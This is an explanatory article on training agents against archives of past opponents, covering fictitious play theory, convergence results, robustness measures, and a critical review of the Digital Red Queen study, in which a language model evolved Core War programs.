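# Training agents against all their past opponents, compared with leagues, populations and co-evolution

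## How training against past opponents works

Self-play trains an agent, typically a program that learns a game, by having it practise against itself, its past versions or closely related agents. It needs no human opponents or records of human games. It also keeps the opposition at roughly the right level, since the opponents get stronger as the agent does. Researchers have applied it to board games, card games, video games and simulated robots.

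Training of this kind usually proceeds in rounds. At the end of each round, the experimenter takes the best agent found, called the champion, and stores a frozen copy that never learns again. The stored copies form an archive, and the sequence of champions, each trained against earlier ones, is a lineage. Forms of self-play differ mainly in which opponents the new agent faces. These may be only the latest champion, the last K champions, where K is the history length, or all earlier champions, as in the Digital Red Queen study of January 2026, which evolved programs for the game Core War.

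Training against old opponents takes computing time, because the hundredth agent has to play ninety-nine others. Whether this helps depends on the game. If agents can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it, an agent that beats the latest champion also beats the older copies, so playing them adds nothing. The older copies matter when the game contains a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

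### Why the latest self is not enough

Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest such game. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. In this example, each agent always plays the same move, and the lineage starts with rock. The best response to an opponent is the strategy that scores highest against it, so an agent trained only against rock learns paper. If each later agent is also trained only against its predecessor, the next one learns scissors and the one after that learns rock again.

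Every champion in this lineage beats its training opponent in every game, so the experimenter sees only perfect scores. But the fourth champion is identical to the first, and from the third onwards each champion loses to the one two places before it. Training against the last two champions (K = 2) lengthens the cycle but doesn't end it. The lineage then runs rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, and so on, and some move always averages at least half a point per game against the two champions in the window.

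### Fictitious play

Training against the whole archive has a much older counterpart in game theory. In 1951 George W. Brown, who had circulated the idea in a RAND Corporation report two years earlier, proposed a procedure for solving two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The procedure goes by the name of fictitious play: each player repeatedly best-responds to the average of the opponent's past play. Let A be the table of payoffs to the first player, and let xₜ and yₜ be the shares of the first t rounds in which the first and second player used each move. The next choices are then

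iₜ₊₁ ∈ argmaxᵢ (A yₜ)ᵢ  and  jₜ₊₁ ∈ argminⱼ (xₜᵀ A)ⱼ.

The first player picks the move that would have scored the most in total against the second player's past moves, and the second player picks the move that would have conceded the least in total against the first player's past moves.

In a symmetric game, where both sides have the same moves and the same prospects, one sequence is enough. As Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, points out, two players who break ties in the same way will always make the same choice. With u(a, b) for the score of a against b, the rule becomes

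aₜ₊₁ ∈ argmaxₐ (1/t) · [u(a, a₁) + u(a, a₂) + … + u(a, aₜ)].

Each new agent trains against all past agents in its lineage, weighted equally. A single fixed move is always among the best responses, because a mixture of moves scores the average of its moves' scores, which can't exceed the highest of them. The training rule therefore doesn't push individual agents towards mixing moves.

The lineage below starts from rock and was worked out by hand, with ties going to the new move. Each move's score is its total against all the agents in the archive. Rock, for instance, gains a point for each scissors agent and loses one for each paper agent.

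| Agent | Its move | Archive (rock, paper, scissors) | Total score of rock, paper, scissors | Next best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | paper |
| 2 | paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | paper |
| 3 | paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | scissors, after a tie |
| 4 | scissors | 1, 2, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | scissors |
| 5 | scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0, −1, 1 | scissors |
| 6 | scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1, −2, 1 | rock, after a tie |
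| 7 | rock | 2, 2, 3 | 1, −1, 0 | rock |
| 8 | rock | 3, 2, 3 | 1, 0, −1 | rock |
| 9 | rock | 4, 2, 3 | 1, 1, −2 | paper, after a tie |
| 10 | paper | 4, 3, 3 | 0, 1, −1 | paper |

From here on, the lineage keeps cycling through the moves, playing each three times in a row, and the archive approaches one third of each. This equal mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. The table also gives the archive's exploitability, which is how much more a best-responding opponent can win against it than against equilibrium play. The best total score never rises above 1, so an opponent who knows the mixture in an archive of t agents can win at most 1/t of a point per game against it, or a hundredth of a point after a hundred agents.

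The tie rule affects how quickly the archive approaches equal thirds. If ties go to the old move instead, the runs have lengths 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 and keep growing. Wang records runs of 1, 3, 5, 7 under a fixed order of preference (rock before paper before scissors). The archive still tends to equal thirds in both cases, but more slowly than when ties go to the new move. With ties going to the old move, an archive of 976 agents holds 36.0% paper, 33.3% rock and 30.7% scissors, and the best response wins about 0.027 of a point per game. With ties going to the new move, it would win about 0.001. Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) proved in *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* that giving ties to the new move has the same effect in larger versions of the game with equal payoffs.

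The average of the archive approaches equilibrium, but the newest agent does not. Agent 976 plays paper in every game, so it always loses to an opponent who plays scissors. To keep the theoretical guarantee, an experimenter has to draw an agent at random from the archive for each game, or train a model to imitate the mixture, rather than deploy the last champion.

The methods also differ when some wins are worth more than others. When all wins count equally, the lineage that trains only against its latest self also averages a third of each move, simply because it rotates through them. If rock's win over scissors counts double, the equilibrium becomes a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. The latest-self lineage still rotates through the moves evenly, so an opponent who always plays rock gains an average of a third of a point per game against its average mix. Fictitious play finds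 the right proportions because each new agent responds to how often each move appears in the archive.

### Where the guarantee holds

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that Brown's procedure works in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. Each such game has a value v, which is the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee and the lowest to which the second player can limit the first. Robinson showed that, as play continues, the most the first player could earn against the second player's average play approaches v, and so does the least the second player could concede against the first player's average play.

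The proof is by induction on the size of the game and considers a long stretch of play. If some move is never a best response during that stretch, the players are in effect playing a smaller game without that move. The theorem already holds for the smaller game, so the exploitability can grow only a little. If every move is a best response at some point in the stretch, the moves' total scores must have stayed close together, which keeps the exploitability small. The argument does not depend on the tie rule.

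Outside zero-sum games the guarantee can fail. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley gave a counterexample in which each player chooses a number from 1 to 3. The first player scores when the numbers match, the second scores when her number is one below his (with 3 counting as one below 1), and otherwise nobody scores. The only equilibrium is again for both players to choose each number a third of the time. Play again cycles through runs of repeated moves, but each run ends up about 1.47 times as long as the one before. Each run therefore makes up about a third of all play to date by the time it ends, so the averages keep moving in a loop that never touches the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, the runs grow by at most a fixed amount each time, so the current run becomes an ever smaller part of the history. Shapley's intuition was that failure requires a game with elements of both coordination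 and competition, and many of the tasks on which people train agents have both.

### How fast the average improves

Robinson's theorem gives no useful bound on how fast play converges. Theorists measure the distance from equilibrium by the duality gap, the sum of what each player could gain by best-responding to the other's average strategy, which is zero only at equilibrium. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, note that Robinson's argument implies that the gap after t steps shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)) in a game with m moves for one player and n for the other. With ten moves each, the exponent is −1/18, and halving the gap could take about 262,000 times as many steps. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks much faster, like 1/√t in every game, so that four times as many steps would halve it.

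Daskalakis and Pan disproved the conjecture in its strong form. In their game, the first player wins a point if both players pick the same one of n moves, and they constructed a sequence of play that converges only at the rate t^(−1/n). The construction depends on breaking every tie in whichever way slows convergence most. Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices*, argued that the conjecture might hold under a fixed tie-breaking rule, and showed that it does for a class of games that includes this one. Lazarsfeld and colleagues showed that it also holds for a large family of rock-paper-scissors games under any tie-breaking rule.

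Wang then refuted the weaker form too, with a ten-move game that has no ties after the opening move and in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/3). The game contains three copies of rock-paper-scissors, linked so that play within one copy cancels the progress made in the others before moving on to the next. The latest result, in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026), is that no single rate of this kind, however slow, covers all games. For every whole number k from 2 upwards, the paper constructs a game with (k+1)² − 5 moves in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k). Halving the gap takes 16 times as many steps in the 20-move game (k = 4) and 256 times as many in the 76-move game (k = 8). A computer proof checker has confirmed the main construction. The paper leaves open which features of a game ensure Karlin's faster rate.

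These games were designed to be slow. In preliminary simulations on random games with random tie-breaking, Daskalakis and Pan saw convergence at about the rate Karlin expected. Ordinary fictitious play gives the newest response a weight of 1/(t+1) in the average, regardless of how good it is. In *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) instead choose the weight at each step, subject to a small minimum, to make the gap as small as possible. They proved a rate of 1/t, with a constant that depends on the game, and their method was faster than the original on random games. Weighting every member of an archive equally is therefore a convention, and probably not the most efficient one.

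All these results assume exact best responses to the exact average, but learning agents only approximate both. Researchers call the learning version fictitious self-play, and often use the term loosely for any training against uniformly sampled past selves. Games like Core War and StarCraft allow so many strategies that bounds which worsen with the number of moves offer no practical assurance. The reason for keeping the archive still applies, as does the warning about the newest agent, but how much robustness an archive adds in a given game has to be measured by experiment.

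### One value, many equilibria

Two runs of the same training procedure can start from different points and reach different equilibria, but in a two-player zero-sum game all equilibria have the same value. Let x be the first player's equilibrium strategy from one run and y the second player's from the other. Strategy x secures at least the value of the game against any opponent, and y concedes at most that value, so when they meet the average result is exactly the value. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so x and y also form an equilibrium. Game theorists call such equilibria interchangeable because players can combine strategies from different ones.

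Agents with the same score can behave differently. One example is a four-move version of rock-paper-scissors in which each move beats the one before it, loses to the one after it and draws with the one opposite. Lazarsfeld and colleagues note that versions with an even number of moves have a continuum of equilibria. In the four-move game with equal payoffs, one equilibrium strategy splits its play evenly between moves 1 and 3, and another between moves 2 and 4. Neither strategy is exploitable and they draw with each other on average, but they share no moves.

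Even a single run may never settle on one strategy. In *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, Moon (2026) gives a small game in which the first player has two moves and the second has three. If the second player had only the first two moves, the first player would have to use each of its own moves half the time. The third move gives the first player a quarter of a point whatever the first player does, which makes every split from 25:75 to 75:25 equally good. Moon proved that in games of this type, where one player's equilibrium strategies fill a whole region and all of them use every move, that player's average strategy never converges to any one of them if it starts outside the region. This is true however ties between equally good moves are broken. The average gets ever closer to the region, so its exploitability approaches zero, but it keeps drifting.

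When experimenters report "convergence", it is therefore important to distinguish convergence within a run, where successive agents change less and less, from convergence across runs, where agents from separate runs become alike. Either kind can apply to scores or to behaviour. In zero-sum games, theory predicts agreement across runs only for the exploitability of the averages, so if separate runs also produce similar behaviour, something else must explain it. The game might have few good strategies, or the runs might share a training method that keeps finding the same ones.

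In cooperative games, even the score can change when agents from different equilibria play together. If one group of drivers keeps to the left and another keeps to the right, each group has a perfect equilibrium among themselves, but a driver from one group who meets a driver from the other has an accident.

### Robust against whom

People use "robust" for at least three properties, and the rock-paper-scissors lineage shows how much they can differ. Agent 6, which plays scissors, was trained against an archive of one rock, two papers and two scissors. It wins two of those five games, draws two and loses one, and no other move does better. This is robustness to past opponents. Training aims to raise this same score, so a high score mostly confirms that the training worked.

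Held-out opponents, which the experimenter uses only for testing, give more independent evidence. A convenient measure is generality, the share of held-out opponents that an agent defeats or ties. Against one rock, one paper and one scissors, agent 6 has a generality of two thirds. This number depends heavily on which opponents are in the test set. Against nine papers and one rock, the same agent would have a generality of 90%.

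A trained adversary is the harshest test of the three. The experimenter freezes the agent and trains a new opponent solely to beat it. Agent 6 loses every game to such an adversary, which only has to learn to play rock. In small games, a computer can calculate the best response, and therefore the agent's exploitability, exactly. In large games, the adversary's winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability. They can prove that the agent has a weakness but not that it has none, because the adversary may have trained badly.

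Being hard to exploit is also different from scoring well. The equal-thirds mixture has an exploitability of zero, but it only draws on average against an opponent who always plays paper, while agent 6 beats that opponent every time. An agent can score better against held-out opponents while becoming easier for a dedicated adversary to beat, or the reverse.

Another limitation of an archive is that it contains only strategies its own lineage has already produced, however often it is replayed. Two other approaches draw opponents from elsewhere. Population methods train many agents at once and use them as one another's opponents or partners. Co-evolution, an older idea from evolutionary computing, evolves two or more populations, or many agents within one, so that the fitness of each depends on the others, as with predators and prey.

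## Core War programs evolved to beat every earlier champion

Core War is a programming game in which players write short programs that fight in the memory of a simulated computer. D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney created it in 1984. A program wins by crashing its opponents while continuing to run. The basic strategies tend to beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, so a program trained only against the latest champion may lose to earlier ones.

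Researchers have evolved Core War programs since the early 1990s, mostly by making random changes to the code. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model make the changes. Their method evolves one program to beat a starting opponent, then a second to beat both that opponent and the first program, and so on. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which says that species must keep adapting just to keep up with competitors that are also adapting. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, describes the method in a web article, also titled *Digital Red Queen*, as a deliberately minimal version of earlier self-play algorithms.

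### How programs attack and die

The programs share a memory called the core, which in this study has 8,000 addresses in a ring. Each address holds one instruction in Redcode, a simple assembly language. The programs take turns executing one instruction at a time. The core doesn't separate code from data, so a program can overwrite its opponents' instructions or its own.

Each program starts with one process, which works through the instructions in order. A process ends when it reaches a DAT instruction, which holds data and can't be executed. A program is out of the battle when its last process ends. The SPL instruction starts an extra process, and a program can have thousands of them. The program still executes only one instruction per turn, so more processes make it harder to kill but slow each process down.

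Corewar Docs' *Warriors*, a guide for players, gives a four-line program called Dwarf as an example. Redcode addresses are relative to the instruction that uses them, so the 3 in Dwarf's first line means "three places further on".

| Address | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ADD #4, 3 | adds 4 to the second number in the DAT at address 3 |
| 1 | MOV 2, @2 | copies that DAT to the address its second number points to |
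| 2 | JMP -2 | goes back to address 0 |
| 3 | DAT #0, #0 | serves as the bomb |

On the first pass the number becomes 4, so the bomb lands four places after address 3, at address 7. The next bombs land at 11, 15 and so on around the ring. After 2,000 bombs, or 6,000 turns, Dwarf has hit every fourth address. The last bomb lands on address 3, where it does no harm. By then, an opponent that fills four consecutive addresses and stays there must contain a bomb, and it loses a process each time one of its processes reaches that bomb.

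Dwarf is a bomber. Coding Horror's blog post *Core War* lists bombing as one of three broad strategies, alongside copying and scanning. A copier fills the core with duplicates of itself, and a scanner searches for enemy code before it attacks. Players nickname bombers rock, copiers paper and scanners scissors. Copies tend to outlast a bomber, a bomber often hits a scanner that is still searching, and a scanner can disable copies faster than they spread. Many strong programs combine two strategies.

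### Rounds, grid and language model

Each run starts from one program written by a human. The first round searches for a program that does well against it, and the best one becomes the first champion. The champion joins the archive, and the next round searches for a program that does well against the whole archive, or against only the last K champions if the history is limited.

Within a round, the search method is MAP-Elites, which sorts solutions by behaviour into a grid and keeps only the best one in each cell. The two axes of the grid are the number of processes a program starts and the number of different addresses it uses during battle, both on a logarithmic scale. The search repeats four steps:

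1. It picks a program from the grid and asks the language model to change it, or occasionally asks for an entirely new program.
2. It runs a battle between the new program and the current opponents 20 times, with random starting positions, and averages the scores.
3. It counts the program's processes and addresses to find the right cell.
4. It puts the program in that cell if the cell is empty or if the program scores higher than the current occupant.

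At the end of the round, the highest-scoring program in the grid becomes the champion. The grid preserves programs that behave unusually, even if they are not yet good, because they compete only with programs in the same cell. A later change may turn one of them into a winner.

The language model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025. Larger models brought no significant improvement in preliminary tests. The prompt explained the rules of Redcode and included several well-known programs as examples. The model didn't learn during a run, so all progress came from which programs the grid kept and passed back to it. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) later extended the method to several language models in *DEI*. They ran the published code with 250 model calls per round, using about 10% of the calls to write new programs and 90% to change existing ones.

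Each round's grid also starts with all earlier champions in it, so the new program can be evolved from any of them, however old. Only those within the history length serve as opponents.

### The fitness function

A program's score depends on how long it survives and how many others survive with it. In a battle of N programs over T time steps, let aᵢ(t) be 1 if program i is still running at step t and 0 if it is not. The fitness of program i is

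fitness(i) = Σₜ (N/T) · aᵢ(t) / [a₁(t) + a₂(t) + … + a_N(t)].

At each step the surviving programs split N/T points equally. If everyone survives to the end, everyone scores 1, however many programs take part.

In a duel of 80,000 steps, the length that Kumar and colleagues used, each step is worth 2/80,000 of a point. If one program dies at step 20,000, the two programs split the points for the first 20,000 steps and get 0.25 each. The survivor then gets all the points for the remaining 60,000 steps, another 1.5, so the final scores are 1.75 and 0.25. If the loser had lasted until step 40,000, the scores would have been 1.5 and 0.5.

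A program therefore scores higher if it kills opponents sooner or survives longer. Early in a search, when no program in the grid can win yet, the search can still favour those that survive longer. In the results, a program "defeats" another if its average score in their duels is higher by any margin.

### How the method departs from fictitious play

Fictitious play would score a new program by its average result in separate duels with each past champion. In Digital Red Queen, the new program and its opponents all fight in the same battle, so the old champions also attack one another. This can change which program scores best.

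Suppose a scanner trains against one bomber and one copier. In separate duels, the bomber kills the scanner at step 40,000, and the scanner kills the copier at the same step. The scanner scores 0.5 and 1.5, an average of 1, which is no better than two draws. Now suppose all three fight together, and the copier kills the bomber at step 20,000, before the bomber has hit the scanner.

| Steps | Programs still running | Points for each |
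|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20,000 | scanner, copier, bomber | 0.25 |
| 20,001 to 40,000 | scanner, copier | 0.375 |
| 40,001 to 80,000 | scanner | 1.5 |

The scanner ends with 2.125 of the 3 points, although it would lose a duel with the bomber. In a real battle, the order of deaths depends on starting positions and details of the code, and averaging over 20 placements reduces some of the effect of luck. But a program can still earn a high score by surviving while its opponents kill one another, and a program that wins every duel might do badly when several opponents bomb it at once.

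Joint battles of three or more programs also fall outside Robinson's theorem, which covers two-player zero-sum games. A duel is equivalent to such a game because it always distributes two points in total.

Kumar and colleagues also depart from fictitious play by testing individual champions, whereas the guarantee for fictitious play applies to the average of the archive. There is no theoretical reason to expect individual champions to improve from round to round, so any improvement is a finding about Core War and this particular search. They might improve here partly because a Core War program can contain more than one strategy, whereas a rock-paper-scissors player has to pick a single move. The paper prints two evolved programs in full, Ring Warrior Enhanced v9 and Spiral Bomber Optimized v22, and one of them combines copying with bombing.

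Finally, a search using only a few hundred suggestions from a language model can't be relied on to find the true best response. It may miss a simple program that would beat the entire archive, especially one that looks nothing like the earlier champions that the grid starts with.

### Specialists against a single opponent

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran the search for one round against each of 294 human-written programs separately. Each run had 1,000 search steps and started without any human-written programs.

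Evolution made a large difference. A single program that the language model wrote without any search defeated 1.7% of the human programs on average. Picking the best of eight such programs separately for each human opponent raised this to 22.1%. After evolution, 89.1% of the human programs lost to at least one of the 294 evolved specialists, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. Comparing 294 programs with eight somewhat favors evolution, because the larger set has far more chances to include a winner.

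The individual specialists were much weaker, defeating or tying an average of 27.9% of the human programs, or about 82 of the 294. A program can therefore be very good against the opponent it trained on and still lose to most others.

### Twenty rounds of champions

For the main experiment, the researchers chose 96 varied human-written programs and started a separate run from each, at several history lengths. They then tested how general the champions were in duels against 317 human-written programs from two public collections.

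Average generality rose over the rounds at every history length. Kumar and colleagues tested whether the slope of this trend differs from zero, but they don't state the gain in percentage points. Generality probably started at around 27.9%, the average for the baseline specialists on a similar test, because a first-round champion is much like a specialist. One of the two programs printed in the paper defeats 254 of the 317 human programs (80.13%) and ties with another 14, so it defeats or ties 84.54%. The researchers picked this program to show what the method can achieve, so its score is weak evidence of how general a typical champion is. When Donaghy and Rastogi ran the original method with four newer language models, generality peaked at between 65% and 78% on average, depending on the model, but they made only a few runs and used their own test set.

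With K = 10, programs meet all their predecessors in only about the first half of each run, although the paper describes this setting as the full version of the method, in which every program does so. The researchers averaged 1,920 grids from the 96 full runs, which works out at 20 rounds per run. From about the eleventh round onwards, the oldest champions drop out of the battle. A program from round 20 trains against the champions of rounds 10 to 19 and may never have met those of rounds 1 to 9.

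The starting program may be an exception. The paper says that at K = 1 a new program faces only the previous champion, but according to Donaghy and Rastogi, the pool of opponents consists of the initial programs plus the champions of the last K rounds. If the original runs also worked this way, the starting program was a permanent opponent even at K = 1.

Kumar and colleagues call the 317 test programs unseen, but do not say whether they removed the 96 starting programs from them. Any direct effect would be tiny, because each run began with a single human program, which can account for at most one of its 317 test results, or 0.3 percentage points. Public collections often contain several versions of the same program, which could raise the figure a little, but not enough to explain a large gain.

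Test programs may also have leaked through the language model, which could have seen some of them during its own training or as examples in its prompt. The 1.7% success rate of its first attempts suggests that it had not memorised many winning programs. The model and its prompt were the same in every round, so prior knowledge alone would not make later champions better than earlier ones.

A given generality is more impressive when the test programs are stronger. The study did not use Core War players' standard benchmark sets, so its champions are hard to rank against the best human-written programs or programs evolved in earlier work.

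Testing is also slow, because measuring one program's generality takes 6,340 simulated duels, with 20 placements against each of 317 opponents. The researchers therefore tried to predict generality from the source code alone. They turned each program's code into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model and fitted a linear formula to those numbers. The formula explained 44% of the variation in generality among programs it had not been fitted to, or 46% with a larger embedding model. The predictions are too imprecise to replace the duels but might be good enough to discard weak candidates early.

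### Fewer cycles with a longer history

Across all runs, Kumar and colleagues counted 77% fewer cycles of three champions with a history length of K = 10 than with K = 1.

We would expect this from the way the champions are selected. If each of three champions from one run defeats all those older than itself, they can't form a cycle, so every cycle includes at least one older champion that defeats a newer one. At K = 10, the search penalises a program for doing badly against any of the last ten champions, while at K = 1 it mostly checks the last one. The drop in cycles shows that training against the archive made champions more robust to past opponents, as intended, but it doesn't measure how well they do against opponents they haven't trained against.

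Two programs that both survive to the end tie with 1 point each, and three programs can't form a cycle if any two of them tie. If champions evolved against a longer history of opponents are harder to kill, some of the reduction in cycles could come from ties between them rather than from newer champions winning.

### What the grid contributes

To test whether the grid matters, the researchers replaced it with a single cell, so the search kept only the best program found so far. The resulting champions scored significantly worse against their training opponents, especially in later rounds, when there were more opponents. A search that keeps only its current leader can easily get stuck, because every new program is a variation on that leader and is kept only if it is an immediate improvement.

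The researchers measured this effect in training scores, so the experiment doesn't show directly how much the grid adds to generality. But it does show that two methods with the same archive can produce very different champions, depending on the quality of the search within each round.

The grids may also help explain why champions do well against opponents they have not faced before. On average, the highest-scoring programs started many processes and used few addresses. Among programs with few processes, those that spread over more of the memory did better. Kumar and colleagues caution that this is a rough guide, because the scores come from battles against different opponents. Still, running thousands of processes is plausibly a general defence, because any opponent has to stop every one of them to kill the program, whatever strategy it uses. A program that evolves this defence against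 one competent attacker could use it against many others.

### How much of the robustness comes from the archive

The paper concludes that evolving against a growing history of opponents produces more robust programs. The experiments support this for the procedure as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the archive. Generality also rose at K = 1, where there is almost no archive to train against, and the paper does not report higher generality with longer histories.

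The most obvious alternative explanation is the amount of search. Because each round starts from the earlier champions, a program in round 20 also builds on the search from the previous 19 rounds. At 250 model calls per round, its total is 5,000 calls, compared with 250 for a first-round champion and 1,000 for one of the specialists in the baseline. The study has no control that runs for the same 20 rounds and passes champions on as usual, but keeps the starting program as the only opponent. If generality rose just as much in that control, the changing opponents would have added nothing.

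There is some reason to doubt that it would, because the specialists had already had as many model calls as four rounds would use at that rate, and they still lost to most human programs. Without a new opponent, further search might only have made them better at beating the same target. But this is a guess, since the researchers did not report such an experiment, and passing champions through a series of fresh grids could itself make a difference.

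The comparison between history lengths also has a flaw that may make the archive look less useful than it is. Even at K = 1, the grid held every earlier champion as a possible ancestor, and the starting program may have been a constant opponent. A program whose ancestors had to beat five champions in turn may keep some of the code that beat each of them, even if it never meets them itself. A stricter test would also remove the old champions from the grid at K = 1, so that each round could build only on the most recent one.

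In their detailed discussion of the results, Kumar and colleagues suggest more cautiously that training against a small but changing set of opponents can create pressure towards generality. This fits the evidence better than the emphasis on a growing history. On this reading, the change in opponents matters most, and remembering the old ones mainly prevents cycles. Programs from the different runs also came to behave somewhat alike, though their source code did not become similar.

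The study did not freeze its final champions and train new programs solely to beat them, so it doesn't show how exploitable they are. The rounds at K = 1 are close to such a test, because each one searches for a program that beats the latest champion. If champions were becoming harder to exploit, later rounds should need more search or fail more often. The baseline suggests that it is hard for a program to resist such a search. With 1,000 search steps per target, the method found at least one program that could beat or tie almost any given human-written program, including many that would have beaten a typical specialist.

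## Why separate Core War runs came to behave alike

Each of the 96 runs in the Core War study started from a different human-written program, and the runs never exchanged programs. Their champions still gradually grew more alike in how they scored against the same test opponents. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution in biology, where separate species evolve similar traits, such as the eyes of mammals and insects. They partly expected champions within a run to stabilize, but found the convergence across runs "largely unexpected".

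### What became alike and what did not

The study describes each champion by its phenotype and its genotype. The phenotype is a list of 317 scores between 0 and 2, one for the champion's duels with each human-written test program. The genotype is the list of numbers that a text-embedding model produces from the champion's source code. The phenotype contains more information than generality does. Two champions that each defeat half of the test programs have the same generality, but their phenotypes are very different if they defeat opposite halves.

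For each round, the researchers measured how much the phenotypes varied across the 96 runs. The usual measure is the average squared distance between each champion's list of scores and the mean list for that round. This variance fell over successive rounds. Within each run, the phenotype also changed less and less from one champion to the next. The variance of the genotypes stayed roughly constant, so the programs' code did not become more similar even though their behavior did.

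The trend is weak. It doesn't appear in every run, and Kumar and colleagues could detect it only by combining many runs. They fitted a logarithmic curve, V(t) = a − b ln t, where V(t) is the variance in round t. On this curve, each doubling of the number of rounds removes the same amount of variance, so full convergence takes exponentially many rounds. If the first 20 rounds removed half of the variance, for example, the curve would reach zero at round 400. If they removed 30%, it would reach zero at about round 22,000. Runs of 20 rounds can't show whether the variance would keep falling or level off long before then.

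The significance tests also call for some caution. Champions from neighbouring rounds share ancestors and opponents, so the points on the curve are not independent. A standard test of the slope assumes independent points, so it would make the trend look more certain than it is.

Kumar and colleagues describe the fall in phenotype variance as a general result and don't give figures for individual history lengths. Those figures would help test one possible explanation, which works only with a long history.

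The flat genotype variance may hide some convergence. The embedding model reads the source code as text, and the language model's programs contain comments and names like "Ring Warrior Enhanced v9", which may affect the measured variance without affecting any battle. Each lineage could also inherit code from its own starting program, which can be in the grid from the first round, so the runs had 96 different human-written ancestors to draw on. These differences could easily mask a small increase in similarity among the parts of the code that decide battles.

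### Separating skill from match-ups

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the search has a "universal attractor", a general-purpose behaviour it tends to approach from any starting point. Whether a game has one depends on how much its results reflect general skill rather than the particular matchup.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed how to separate the two. Let φ(v, w) be the advantage of agent v over agent w, for instance v's probability of winning minus one half, so that φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). Let the rating f(v) be v's average advantage over all agents. Then

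φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w).

The difference in ratings is the transitive part of the game, or skill. The remainder, c, is the cyclic part. It averages zero for every agent, so an agent that does better against some opponents than its rating predicts must do worse than predicted against others. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (2022) points out that any table of pairwise results splits this way.

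Here are two made-up games between agents A, B and C, whose ratings are 0.05, 0 and −0.05 in both.

| Match | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part, game 1 | Advantage, game 1 | Cyclic part, game 2 | Advantage, game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| B against C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| A against C | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

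In game 1, A beats both of the others and there is no cycle. In game 2, C beats A, which completes a cycle. Counting cycles, as the Core War study did, therefore misses cyclic effects too small to turn a win into a loss.

In a purely transitive game, 96 separate runs would come to behave alike as they improved, whatever they started from. The choice of training opponent would make no difference, because the highest-rated agent would have the biggest advantage over every opponent. Two champions with the same rating would also have identical phenotypes, because their ratings would determine all their results.

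The opposite extreme is the disc game, an example from Balduzzi and colleagues. Each agent is a point on a disc, and it beats agents up to half a turn away in one direction and loses to those in the other. Every agent has a rating of zero, and three points spaced evenly around the edge behave like rock, paper and scissors. No behaviour is best, so separate runs have nothing to converge on.

Core War lies somewhere in between. Researchers could examine this using the existing results by dividing each champion's phenotype into its average score and its pattern of better and worse results around that average. If only the averages became more alike, the runs reached similar levels of skill. If the patterns did too, the champions also came to share strengths and weaknesses, which is closer to what people usually mean by a common behaviour.

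### Games shaped like spinning tops

A game can have many cycles and still have an attractor if the cycles become rarer among the strongest players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, proposed that most games people play for enjoyment have this structure. They picture such a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the variety of strategies that beat one another in cycles at that level. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards both ends, because there are few ways to play perfectly or to lose to everybody.

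Czarnecki and colleagues measure a game's shape by taking a table of results between many agents and finding its Nash equilibrium. The agents in the equilibrium mixture form the first cluster. The researchers then remove those agents, find the equilibrium of the rest to get the second cluster, and repeat until no agents are left. Suppose a game has strong and weak versions of rock, paper and scissors, and every strong version beats every weak one. The first cluster contains the three strong versions and the second contains the three weak ones. A cluster's place in the order measures skill, and its size measures how cyclic the game is at that level. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any later cluster when the two play each other, although individual members may lose to weaker agents.

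They applied the method to nine games, mostly board games small enough to simulate many times, such as tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each board game they created about 1,000 agents by varying how far ahead a search program looked and which random moves it made. They included agents that tried to lose, so that the sample would cover the lowest levels of skill. In all nine games the clusters were largest at middle levels of skill.

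Records of human play show a similar pattern. *JiangJun* (2023) analysed more than 10,000 online games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) and found the most cyclic play at middle ratings. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) used records from two chess servers and found that clusters of strategies never contained many more than 50.

Cluster size matters for training because it determines how many opponents an agent needs. Czarnecki and colleagues proved this for a simplified game in which strategies form layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within layers. Training keeps a fixed number of strategies and repeatedly replaces one of them with a new strategy that beats them all. The new strategy can't come from a lower layer than the best current one, because it would lose to it. It can come from the same layer until the set contains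 that whole layer. Then the next strategy has to come from a higher layer, because no strategy in a layer can beat the whole layer. Training therefore reaches the top if at least one strategy in the set is above the largest layer and the set is at least as large as the highest layer it occupies. If all the strategies start below the largest layer, the set must be at least as large as that layer.

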